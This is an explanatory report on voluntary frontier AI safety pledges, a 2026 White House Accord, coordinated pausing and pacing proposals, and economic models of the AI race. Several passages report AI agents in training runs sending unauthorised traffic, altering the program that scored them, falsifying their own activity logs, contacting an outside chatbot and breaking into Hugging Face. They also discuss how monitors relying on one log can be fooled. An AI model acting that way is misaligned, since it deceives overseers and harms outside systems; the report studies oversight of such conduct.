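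The fullest account of the plan is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on The Information's reporting. The new authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, specify how companies should carry out their existing promises and accredit independent auditors. The planners had not decided whether the authority would test models itself. They expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first assessments, and some people in the industry feared that the authority would exclude such competitors from setting the standards.

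FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. Without similar backing, the new authority would have little power over a company that refused to join or left.

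## Pledges made to governments: Seoul in 2024 and the White House in 2026

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would have no government backing. Developers have also made voluntary promises directly to governments, which can pass a law if the promises fail. They made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026.

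### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the Biden administration that they would test their models, partly with outside testers, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. They also promised to share what they learned about dangers, guard the weights of unreleased models and encourage outsiders to report flaws. Other promises were to publish reports on important new models, develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, study harms such as bias, and use AI on major social problems. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

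Sixteen companies, including firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company had to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk in this framework and explain what it would do if a model reached them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

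Trump signed the one-page Accord with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the two earlier pledges.

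| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 16 at first, later 20 | 6 |
| Main duties | Testing, sharing information, protecting weights, reporting on new models | A published safety framework, and no model whose risk stays above the threshold | Four layers of controls and audits, and regular meetings on standards |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework | None |
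| Who checks | The companies, with some outside testing | The companies, which must explain what part outsiders play | An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board |
| Penalty for a breach | None | None | None |

The Accord has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model. A signatory that finds a serious problem has to fix it, but may keep training and selling models in the meantime.

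### The four layers

The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them separately. Both report to an independent committee of the board, which must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

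Suppose an AI agent in a training run finds a way onto the internet. The controls should detect and stop it. If the monitoring software misses it, the internal team or the auditor should find the gap when they test the software. If the engineers then delay the repair because a product launch is near, the board committee should insist on it. The Accord thus covers harm that occurs before a model is released, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents happened that summer.

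The layers add less protection if they all depend on the same information. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents had also altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs.

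If monitoring software, an internal team and an auditor each independently miss one fault in five, all three will miss one fault in 125. If all three rely on one log that is false one time in five, they will miss at least one fault in five. An auditor therefore needs records that neither the model nor the team running it can change. The Accord does not mention such records.

It also leaves the choice of auditor to the company. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor or set method of testing, though the signatories are to work out standards at their meetings. Two companies could both report a clean audit after tests of very different difficulty. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) notes that companies do not have to report the result at all.

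Rosenbacke and colleagues want independent overseers, meaning outsiders whom the developer neither pays nor controls. Their model is bank supervision. A bank supervisor is paid by the state or through a levy on all banks, and can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and finally freeze a product or withdraw a licence. The Accord doesn't require auditors to have any of these protections or powers. The paper cites Arthur Andersen as a warning, because the accounting firm took millions from Enron and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed.

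As a remedy, it proposes a pooled fund that all the developers would pay into and an independent body would run. This would stop a company from punishing a critical auditor by cutting off its fees. The fund would not make the auditor's advice binding, so the paper also proposes a contract that lets the overseer stop certain actions, such as a training run above a stated size. Even with that contract, oversight may fail if the overseer hesitates to use its power. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

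### How well companies kept the earlier promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments. They wrote a detailed rubric for the eight promises and applied it to each company's public disclosures. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 52%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, so the other five averaged about 54%.

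These scores measure disclosure, which is only part of compliance. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have good reason to keep some security details private. Two years after the first signatures, outsiders therefore had no good way to tell whether the 11 companies with low scores had protected their weights. Companies also have little reason to be careful themselves when they cannot check whether rivals are keeping their promises.

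The Seoul commitments were easier to check because they required companies to publish a safety framework by a set date. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR found that 12 of the 20 signatories had done so. Mistral of France and Zhipu of China were among the eight that had not. The number was still 12 when METR compared the frameworks again in December 2025. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, later published the weights of GLM-5.2, so its lack of a framework mattered more than it would have for a company with a weak model.

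Counting documents also gives some companies too much credit. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models it was not yet developing. It said it would finish a revised version within three months, but it took six.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. In April it told TechCrunch that this version was experimental and that a report would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short report on 16 April. That August, *Time* reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which include being open about risks and about any testing by outsiders. Google replied that it was keeping them.

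Under the 2023 commitments, Google had also promised to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The promise does not specify whether a public release happens when anybody can start using a model or when the developer declares it generally available, and it does not require the report to appear on the same day. Google's report came out 22 days after anybody could start using the model and two months before Google declared it generally available on 17 June.

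The earlier date is the better reading, because an experimental label does not change what a model can do for someone who wants to misuse it, and Google was already inviting the public to try this one. But this argument relies on the purpose of the promise, and Google could respond by pointing to its wording. A regulator would have fixed the date in advance or ruled on the dispute, but the lawmakers could only write a letter.

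The Accord has the same weakness in the clause that most directly addresses the accidents of 2026. Companies must have controls to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". On a strict reading, any break-in by a model breaches the clause. On a looser reading, the clause requires a serious effort, so a company with good controls complies even if a model occasionally gets past them.

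Nine days before the signing, an agent from one of OpenAI's training runs contacted an outside chatbot. Had this happened under the Accord, it would have been a breach on the strict reading, but on the looser one OpenAI could have pointed out that it noticed the agent and stopped the run. The strict reading gives companies a reason to hide small accidents, while the looser one makes it hard to say when controls are bad enough to count as a breach. A clearer clause would have required companies to report every unauthorised access within a set number of days, whoever was at fault.

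### What such pledges are good for

A pledge is quicker to make than a law. The companies signed the Accord within three months of the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas the European Union's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. A pledge can also cover companies in countries that would never agree on a common law, as the Seoul commitments did.

The Seoul text also gave those companies a common way to describe severe risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks, but other developers had to decide for the first time which risks they would refuse to take, and put that in writing. METR could compare the documents because they covered the same questions.

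Legislators who write a law after a pledge can learn from what companies found practical, though they may also copy terms that were merely convenient for the companies. The Accord's signatories accept in its text that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and several legislatures have already made safety frameworks compulsory.

Even without a new law, a pledge may matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, explains that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, including for companies that did not sign. After an accident at a company with no outside auditor, an injured party could point out that six large competitors had promised to use one. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give this, since the promise was voluntary.

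Rosenbacke and colleagues offer some historical support for starting small. They examined 50 older safeguards, from referees to product recalls, and found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. For example, before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks belonged to a clearing house that inspected members when rumours spread about them and published the results. Banks that failed the inspection faced suspension or expulsion. Legislation later replaced this arrangement.

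The comparison is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list of safeguards that still exist, or that people still remember, will leave out most of the promises that led nowhere. Also, the clearing house could hurt a bank by expelling it, while a company that ignores the Accord loses no service it needs from the other signatories.

### Who can object

Rost uses a test of accountability with three conditions. Outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation does, and a competent body must be able both to compel an explanation and to impose consequences. American regulation of medical devices meets all three, because the Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of its decisions, holds advisory hearings and can withdraw a device from the market.

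The voluntary pledges mostly fail this test. The 2023 and Seoul commitments gave outsiders some information but created no body that could demand an explanation. The Accord's board committees can question executives and insist on repairs, but each committee belongs to the company it is supposed to judge, and its members have a duty to shareholders, who may gain from a fast release.

The people a model might harm have no part in these arrangements. Rost also asks whether people affected by a decision can challenge it, have it reviewed and get it overturned. A business whose servers an AI agent has broken into can sue under ordinary law, as it could before the Accord, but it has no right to see the audit or put its case to the board committee. Microsoft did slightly better two weeks before the Accord, when it published a draft code of conduct for its own models and invited public comments for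 six weeks, though it remained free to ignore them.

Companies can also change their pledges without asking the governments that received them. The Seoul text lets a signatory revise its approach as the science develops, as long as it explains the change publicly. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it replaced its general promise to pause with one that depends on competitors. The Seoul promise not to deploy a model above the threshold had no exception for competition. Anthropic can still argue that it kept the commitment, because it set the thresholds itself and published its reasons. This is a fair defence based on the wording, but a government that welcomed the promise in 2024 is unlikely to have expected it.

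Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The Accord sets no limit on the speed of development, and in Gan's economic model it would not slow the race.

### What has happened since the Accord

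Most of the known follow-up has come from the government. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not name its members or explain what it would do.

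The Force had begun work by the end of October. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Force is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies responsible for wrongdoing. Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's vice-chairs, also heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. The FTC is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel executives to testify and hand over documents.

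This investigation could give the promises some legal force, although it does not enforce the Accord itself. If a company falsely tells customers that an independent auditor checks its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. A company can avoid that risk by saying as little as possible about its audits, which the Accord permits.

METR's work inside Anthropic fits the layer of outside auditing, as does OpenAI's November agreement with four outside firms. The Accord probably deserves little credit for either, because METR had started in August and both companies had publicly committed to embedded evaluators before they signed. An audit at a signatory with no such earlier plan would be better evidence of the Accord's effect.

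The developers could make their compliance easier to judge without waiting for the government or for one another. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to name the person who can stop a training run or a release, and to state when that power took effect. A developer should also publish how many decisions changed after someone objected, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop. Rivals would learn little about a company's technology from these facts, so the usual excuse of trade secrets is weak.

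## Plans to slow down together: coordinated pausing and pacing the frontier

None of the pledges to governments required a developer to stop because a rival had found a danger. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed such a requirement in *Coordinated pausing*. When one company's model turned out to be dangerous, every company would have to halt similar work until someone had dealt with the problem. The 2026 plans mostly aim at pacing, which would slow the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

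### How a coordinated pause would work

The scheme starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons. A model fails if it turns out to have such a capability. Its developer then stops training it, stops work on similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and holds back related research.

The other developers learn of the failure from the company, a public announcement or a third party, and take the same steps with their own similar models. Meanwhile, the first company isolates the failed model, works out why it failed and tries to make it safer. Work resumes when the model passes a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the test it failed.

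Such a pause is easier to justify than a general moratorium, because it starts only after a test finds dangerous capabilities and doesn't stop unrelated work. But Alaga and Schuett do not define how dangerous a model must be to fail, or how similar another model must be for its developer to stop. A low threshold would halt the industry often, while a high one might miss models that warrant a pause. In a survey they cite, 93% of 51 experts thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Agreement was probably that high largely because "sufficiently" let each expert assume their own threshold.

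### Four versions and one dangerous model

Suppose a company called Alder finds that its new model can take over a well-defended computer network without help. Its rival Birch plans to release a similar model in three weeks, and a third company, Cedar, is still training one. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run a pause that differ in who controls it.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that work stops | Who decides when it resumes |
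|---|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | The companies or outsiders | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | Each company for itself |
| Mutual agreement | An outside auditor | The other companies | The companies together |
| Shared auditor | One auditor for all the companies | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Under public pressure, Alder might choose a milder test that its model passes, or withhold the result. If Alder does publish, Birch can claim that its own model is different and launch it anyway. Nobody outside Cedar can tell whether it has stopped training. Events in the summer of 2026 were fairly close to this version, since OpenAI and Anthropic each decided alone what to pause and when to resume.

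A mutual agreement adds a contract and a penalty. Courts often make a company pay for breaking a contract but seldom force it to do what it promised. If the penalty is $200 million and Birch expects to earn an extra $500 million by launching on time, it will launch and pay the penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest linking penalties to revenue, so that breaking the agreement costs too much. Cedar can still refuse to sign. An agreement between rivals to stop work may also violate competition law, and that question has since reached the courts.

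A shared auditor would give all three models the same test and could warn Birch and Cedar without Alder having to talk to them. Alaga and Schuett think this version comes close to the best balance between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. The plan fails if the auditor's test misses the dangerous ability or if Cedar won't hire the auditor. The auditor would also be an attractive target for thieves, because it would handle several companies' secrets, probably with weaker security than theirs.

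Under a legal duty to pause, Cedar cannot opt out unless it is in a country without such a law. But lawmakers need time to write the law and may define danger badly. If it covers biological weapons but not hacking, Alder's model does not trigger the duty. A government that wants its AI industry to grow may also expect the regulator to let Birch go ahead. Alaga and Schuett still think developers should eventually have a legal duty to pause, partly because it is the only version in which a democratic body takes part in the decision.

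Every version also depends on tests that a company cannot easily cheat. A developer could train a model to pass the tests without making it any safer, so auditors would have to keep some of their questions secret. They would also have to confirm that the company releases the same model they tested, for instance by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights.

### From pausing to pacing

In July 2026, employees of leading developers signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts 1,134 signatories, slightly fewer than Axios did. The signatories did not ask any developer to slow down alone.

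On 3 September, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California, all sponsors of AI safety laws, urged developers to immediately negotiate a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). The lawmakers also wanted government action, but expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

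The lawmakers' letter resembles Alaga and Schuett's mutual agreement, but without the penalty. The companies were to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" their race for capabilities. The lawmakers did not explain how to compare the two, which have no common unit. They also let the companies set the terms, so the companies could have agreed on something undemanding.

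Nine days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a large group of agents could attack targets nobody had assigned. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and the break-in did little economic harm.

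Amodei also said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive, cheat or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. Researchers could therefore have learned little about these dangers by studying them. Current models can do all of these things, and Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of research on them, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

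He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who check its safety practices from inside.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

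Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. OpenAI's Altman backed the idea of pacing, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator could tell whether a developer went on training another model during a pause, while someone who tests a finished model can find out only what that model does. Amodei wants evaluators to use their employee-like access to report incidents, examine how a company trains its models and check whether it keeps its commitments.

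If Birch had promised to stop a training run, for example, an evaluator could check how its chips had been used and talk to the engineers responsible. To hide the run, Birch would have to falsify its records and persuade several employees to stay quiet, which would be much harder than misleading someone who visits for a day.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work alongside staff at some banks. Both can see problems before the institution reports them. But a bank cannot remove its supervisor, while an evaluator working under a voluntary arrangement depends on the company's continued cooperation. The company can also limit what the evaluator publishes, as Anthropic did with METR.

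The law Amodei later outlined would require every frontier company to admit evaluators. Companies could no longer end the arrangement when it became inconvenient, but the law would also have to settle what evaluators may see and publish. Alaga and Schuett suggest that auditors could inspect model weights in a closed room without a network connection. This would protect the weights from theft, though companies would still worry about revealing other secrets.

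### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November, Amodei turned his plan into five principles for legislation on frontier AI, which the Spanish-language news site Diario TI describes in detail. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If they found an unacceptable risk, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. The third principle is the requirement that companies admit embedded evaluators.

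The other two deal directly with speed. One is a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days after training a much more capable model, a longer version of Anthropic's 14-day wait. The other would have a qualified agency set capability thresholds and regulators block models that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

His law would cover only frontier companies. Lotz reports that he wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, one company's failed test would stop work at its rivals, but none of the five principles would have this effect.

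A few hours later, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their concern is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be impossible to control if people could no longer understand it. They therefore want limits on how far AI may exceed people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

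Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Diario TI adds that they give government no specific role. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said the details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Altman and Brockman also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They invited other developers to make the same commitment. The commitment includes no test for when people are losing control, so a company could sign it without changing what it does.

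### How a waiting period slows self-improvement

The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement without human involvement, which Amodei thinks may soon be possible. According to Freedom Bunker, he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research once the company is allowed to use it. Until then, researchers keep working with the best model they are already allowed to use. The table shows the day they finish each model.

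| Model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Second | 180 | 187 | 210 | 225 |
| Third | 210 | 224 | 270 | 285 |
| Fourth | 225 | 246 | 300 | 330 |
| Fifth | 233 | 261 | 330 | 360 |

With a 60-day wait, for instance, researchers work at the old speed for the first 60 days after finishing the first model, which gets them halfway to the second. They then work twice as fast and finish in 30 more days. Without any wait, the time between models halves each time, so the company would in theory have built an unlimited number of models by day 240. With a wait of 60 or 90 days, it would have built two.

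The numbers are invented, and in practice better research cannot entirely remove the computing time a training run takes. But the example also shows a weakness in the proposal. A company can keep training new models during the wait, so they can pile up. With a 90-day wait, the company finishes the fourth and fifth models while the third is still waiting, and the people studying them would fall further behind with each model. An agency could respond by extending the wait, which Amodei would allow, or by using the capability thresholds to block further training.

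Companies might also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps. If each model were 10% better than the last, capability would almost double after seven models. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a full wait.

Alaga and Schuett raise a related problem with pauses. If researchers keep improving their methods while large training runs are on hold, they can combine the improvements afterwards and produce a sudden jump in capability. A pause that covers only training runs or releases may therefore delay a danger without reducing it.

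### Why companies' scores are hard to compare

Limiting capability requires a way to measure it. Computing power is relatively easy to count, but a fixed cap on it limits capability less as better methods get more out of the same chips. Amodei prefers thresholds based on what models can do. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a measure called perplexity, which Altman and Brockman adopted as part of their plan.

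Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give each possible next token a probability. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that a model gave to the tokens that actually came next in a text of *n* tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower score is better, and a model that gave the right token a 50% chance every time would score 0.69. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's main set of test data. OpenAI's models became much better at mathematics and hacking below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. A limit just above that range would stop developers before their models reached it.

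Companies test on different texts, so the same model can score differently at each. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on computer code and 1.1 on conversation. On a test set that is 80% code, it scores 0.62 (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.1). On one that is 20% code, it scores 0.98. If the limit were 0.7, the model would have crossed it on the first test set and still be well above it on the second. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average again. Microsoft's head of AI said more generally that developers' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

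An outside body could address this by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the score per character. But perplexity would still not capture everything that makes a model dangerous. Mint's *Explained* lists problems that Pachocki acknowledges. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a much more powerful model. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, and near it small improvements would represent large gains in ability.

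OpenAI therefore wants to use perplexity alongside other tests. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) calls it a good candidate for one of these measures and thanks OpenAI for publishing its scores, though this put the company at some disadvantage. Diario TI reports that Amodei also welcomed it as a step towards a common measure.

It is even less clear what a company must achieve to pass the first limit. Altman and Brockman want the decision to depend on whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Pachocki mentions one possible milestone, a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. IBTimes' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that his proposal does not define the milestone or name anyone to verify it.

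### Would the rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now chairs a presidential council on science and technology, suspects the leading developers of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules in their own favour, often to keep competitors out. The Tribune reported that after Amodei's September essay, Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down without asking for new laws first. In his view, they set the pace of development, so nothing prevents them from reducing it.

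Sacks also thinks AI developers already have good business reasons to be careful, because customers dislike unpredictable models and a damaging cyberattack could expose a company to huge lawsuits. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of requiring official approval. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article hostile to Anthropic, quotes him comparing compulsory tests before release to queueing for a driving licence. He expects the wait to slow American companies badly.

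Amodei can answer that his law would exempt small companies. But it would apply to a start-up once it reached the frontier, which is when it would begin to threaten the leaders. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $50 billion and 10% at one with $500 million. Fees proportional to revenue would reduce the difference.

Anthropic's lobbying partly supports Sacks's suspicion. According to Diario TI, a draft bill from Anthropic that became known in October would have overridden state laws, whereas Amodei's proposal in his essay would let states go further. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI and law, argues that Anthropic lobbies for minimal oversight whatever it recommends in its essays. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the law, but a law may still be necessary.

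Sacks is right that a company can slow down without permission, and both companies did so for a few weeks in 2026. A longer slowdown by two developers would let the others overtake them. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for an advance in its Gemini models. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and thezvi agrees with him that liability alone does not give companies strong enough incentives.

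Companies could also abuse a coordinated pause. Alaga and Schuett warn that a leading developer might falsely report a dangerous result to hold back its competitors, and that a lagging one might do the same to catch up. They recommend open testing procedures and protection for whistleblowers. Faking a result would require several teams to cooperate, so the company would run a considerable risk of exposure.

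### Rivals who keep going

A slowdown could also benefit companies that never agreed to it. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei shares some of this concern, and opposes a complete halt partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. He wants to combine pacing with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote use of data centres, so that Chinese developers cannot continue at full speed.

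In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated the danger of China catching up during a pause. They expected pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, and export controls to hold its companies back. They also thought Chinese companies had less reason to build frontier language models because they feared trouble with the Communist Party. That last argument is less convincing now, since by July 2026 models from Z.ai and DeepSeek were only months behind the frontier in hacking.

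How much a slowdown would matter depends on its length and the size of the lead. Amodei puts American developers' lead at six to twelve months at its largest. In the example with five models, a 60-day wait delays the fifth by about 98 days, which is just over half of a six-month lead and about a quarter of a twelve-month lead. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does and leaves the country room for reasonable precautions. If so, the United States could wait this long once, but repeating the wait for years would require China to slow down too.

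Alaga and Schuett ask participating developers not to publish the weights of frontier models, because developers can't restrict access to weights after publishing them. But if Cedar stayed outside the agreement and published its weights, everyone would have access to a model that could take over a network, even though Alder and Birch had stopped. Their pause would then be useful mainly for warning defenders and repairing software.

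### The cost of delayed benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, a slowdown would delay those cures, and people would die who could have been saved. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

One way to weigh this is to compare expected losses. Let *B* be the number of lives lost by delaying the benefits for a year, *L* the number a catastrophe would cost, and *r* the amount by which a year's delay reduces the probability of that catastrophe. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if

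*r* × *L* > *B*.

If *B* is one million and the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, the delay has to make it more than one percentage point less likely. If it would kill 10 million, the reduction has to be more than ten percentage points. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these, so the formula cannot settle the question. But it does show that a person can accept Amodei's hopes for medicine and still support a slowdown, or accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose one.

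Pacing should forgo fewer of the lives AI could save than stopping altogether would. Medical researchers could keep using existing models, so *B* would include only the additional lives that newer ones would have saved in that year. But a slowdown imposes this loss on patients who did not agree to it, just as a race imposes a risk on bystanders. This is a reason for a public decision, and Amodei lists more time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

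### When the regulator is wrong

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei's plan has a single point of failure. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but does not explain how to control the officials who could shut it down. A regulator might block a safe model or approve a dangerous one. Alaga and Schuett worry more about dangerous models being approved, because a government may not want its regulator to obstruct a profitable industry.

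Several auditors would be less likely than one to miss a danger, especially if they used different tests, but they would also raise more false alarms. If each of four auditors wrongly failed a safe model 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so about 19% of the time. Frequent unnecessary pauses would cost money and could make people take later warnings less seriously.

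A law could limit these mistakes by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, decide by a deadline and defend its decisions in court. The deadline would also answer part of Sacks's complaint about queues, but the law would have to specify whether the company could proceed if the regulator missed it. Making the company wait would be safer when a mistake could cause irreversible harm, but it would give the regulator less reason to hurry.

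### Whether the plans go far enough

thezvi supports much of Amodei's outline but thinks it is too weak. Leading developers already test their models and invite outsiders to test them, so a law requiring this would change little unless a bad result had consequences. He also doubts that lawmakers could write a requirement for risk reports that Meta or xAI would find hard to satisfy on paper. As an example of the problem, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate one.

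The power to block a model would address part of this criticism, because failing a test would then have a serious consequence. But Amodei has not said what test result would lead a regulator to block a model. Until someone specifies that, a company could pass every audit and keep its current pace.

thezvi's deeper disagreement is over whether careful management can make superintelligence safe at all. Amodei believes it can, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise that it had been wrong. He would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country and company. Under such a pause, no authoritarian state could get ahead. Amodei could then oppose it only on the grounds that AI will bring great benefits and that it is possible to build it safely.

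## Would slowing down hold without a rule? Two economic models

Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without asking for a law first. This works only if companies that slow down have a reason to stay slow. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange on the subject at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

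Two economic models from later that year lead to different conclusions about how much enforcement a slowdown needs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which the same two economists published in September, companies can keep each other slow without a rule if the danger is high enough and each can see the other's progress. In Gan's model, from November, a promise to slow down holds only if a rule binds every company.

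### A race against a safety threshold

The September model has two companies. Each chooses a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (racing), which it can change at any time. A year of racing adds one unit of capability.

Meanwhile, a safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle so far, rises at a fixed rate *g*, also between 0 and 1. If *g* is 0.6, another 0.6 units of capability become safe each year. No disaster can happen while the more capable company is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can happen at any time and end both companies' profits for good. The hazard λ measures how likely this is. A λ of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5% chance each year.

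Two companies that are level with each other and with the threshold can stay there if both move at speed *g*. This is called pacing, and it carries no risk. If one company is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait.

A company's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by β for each unit of its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at an annual rate *r*.

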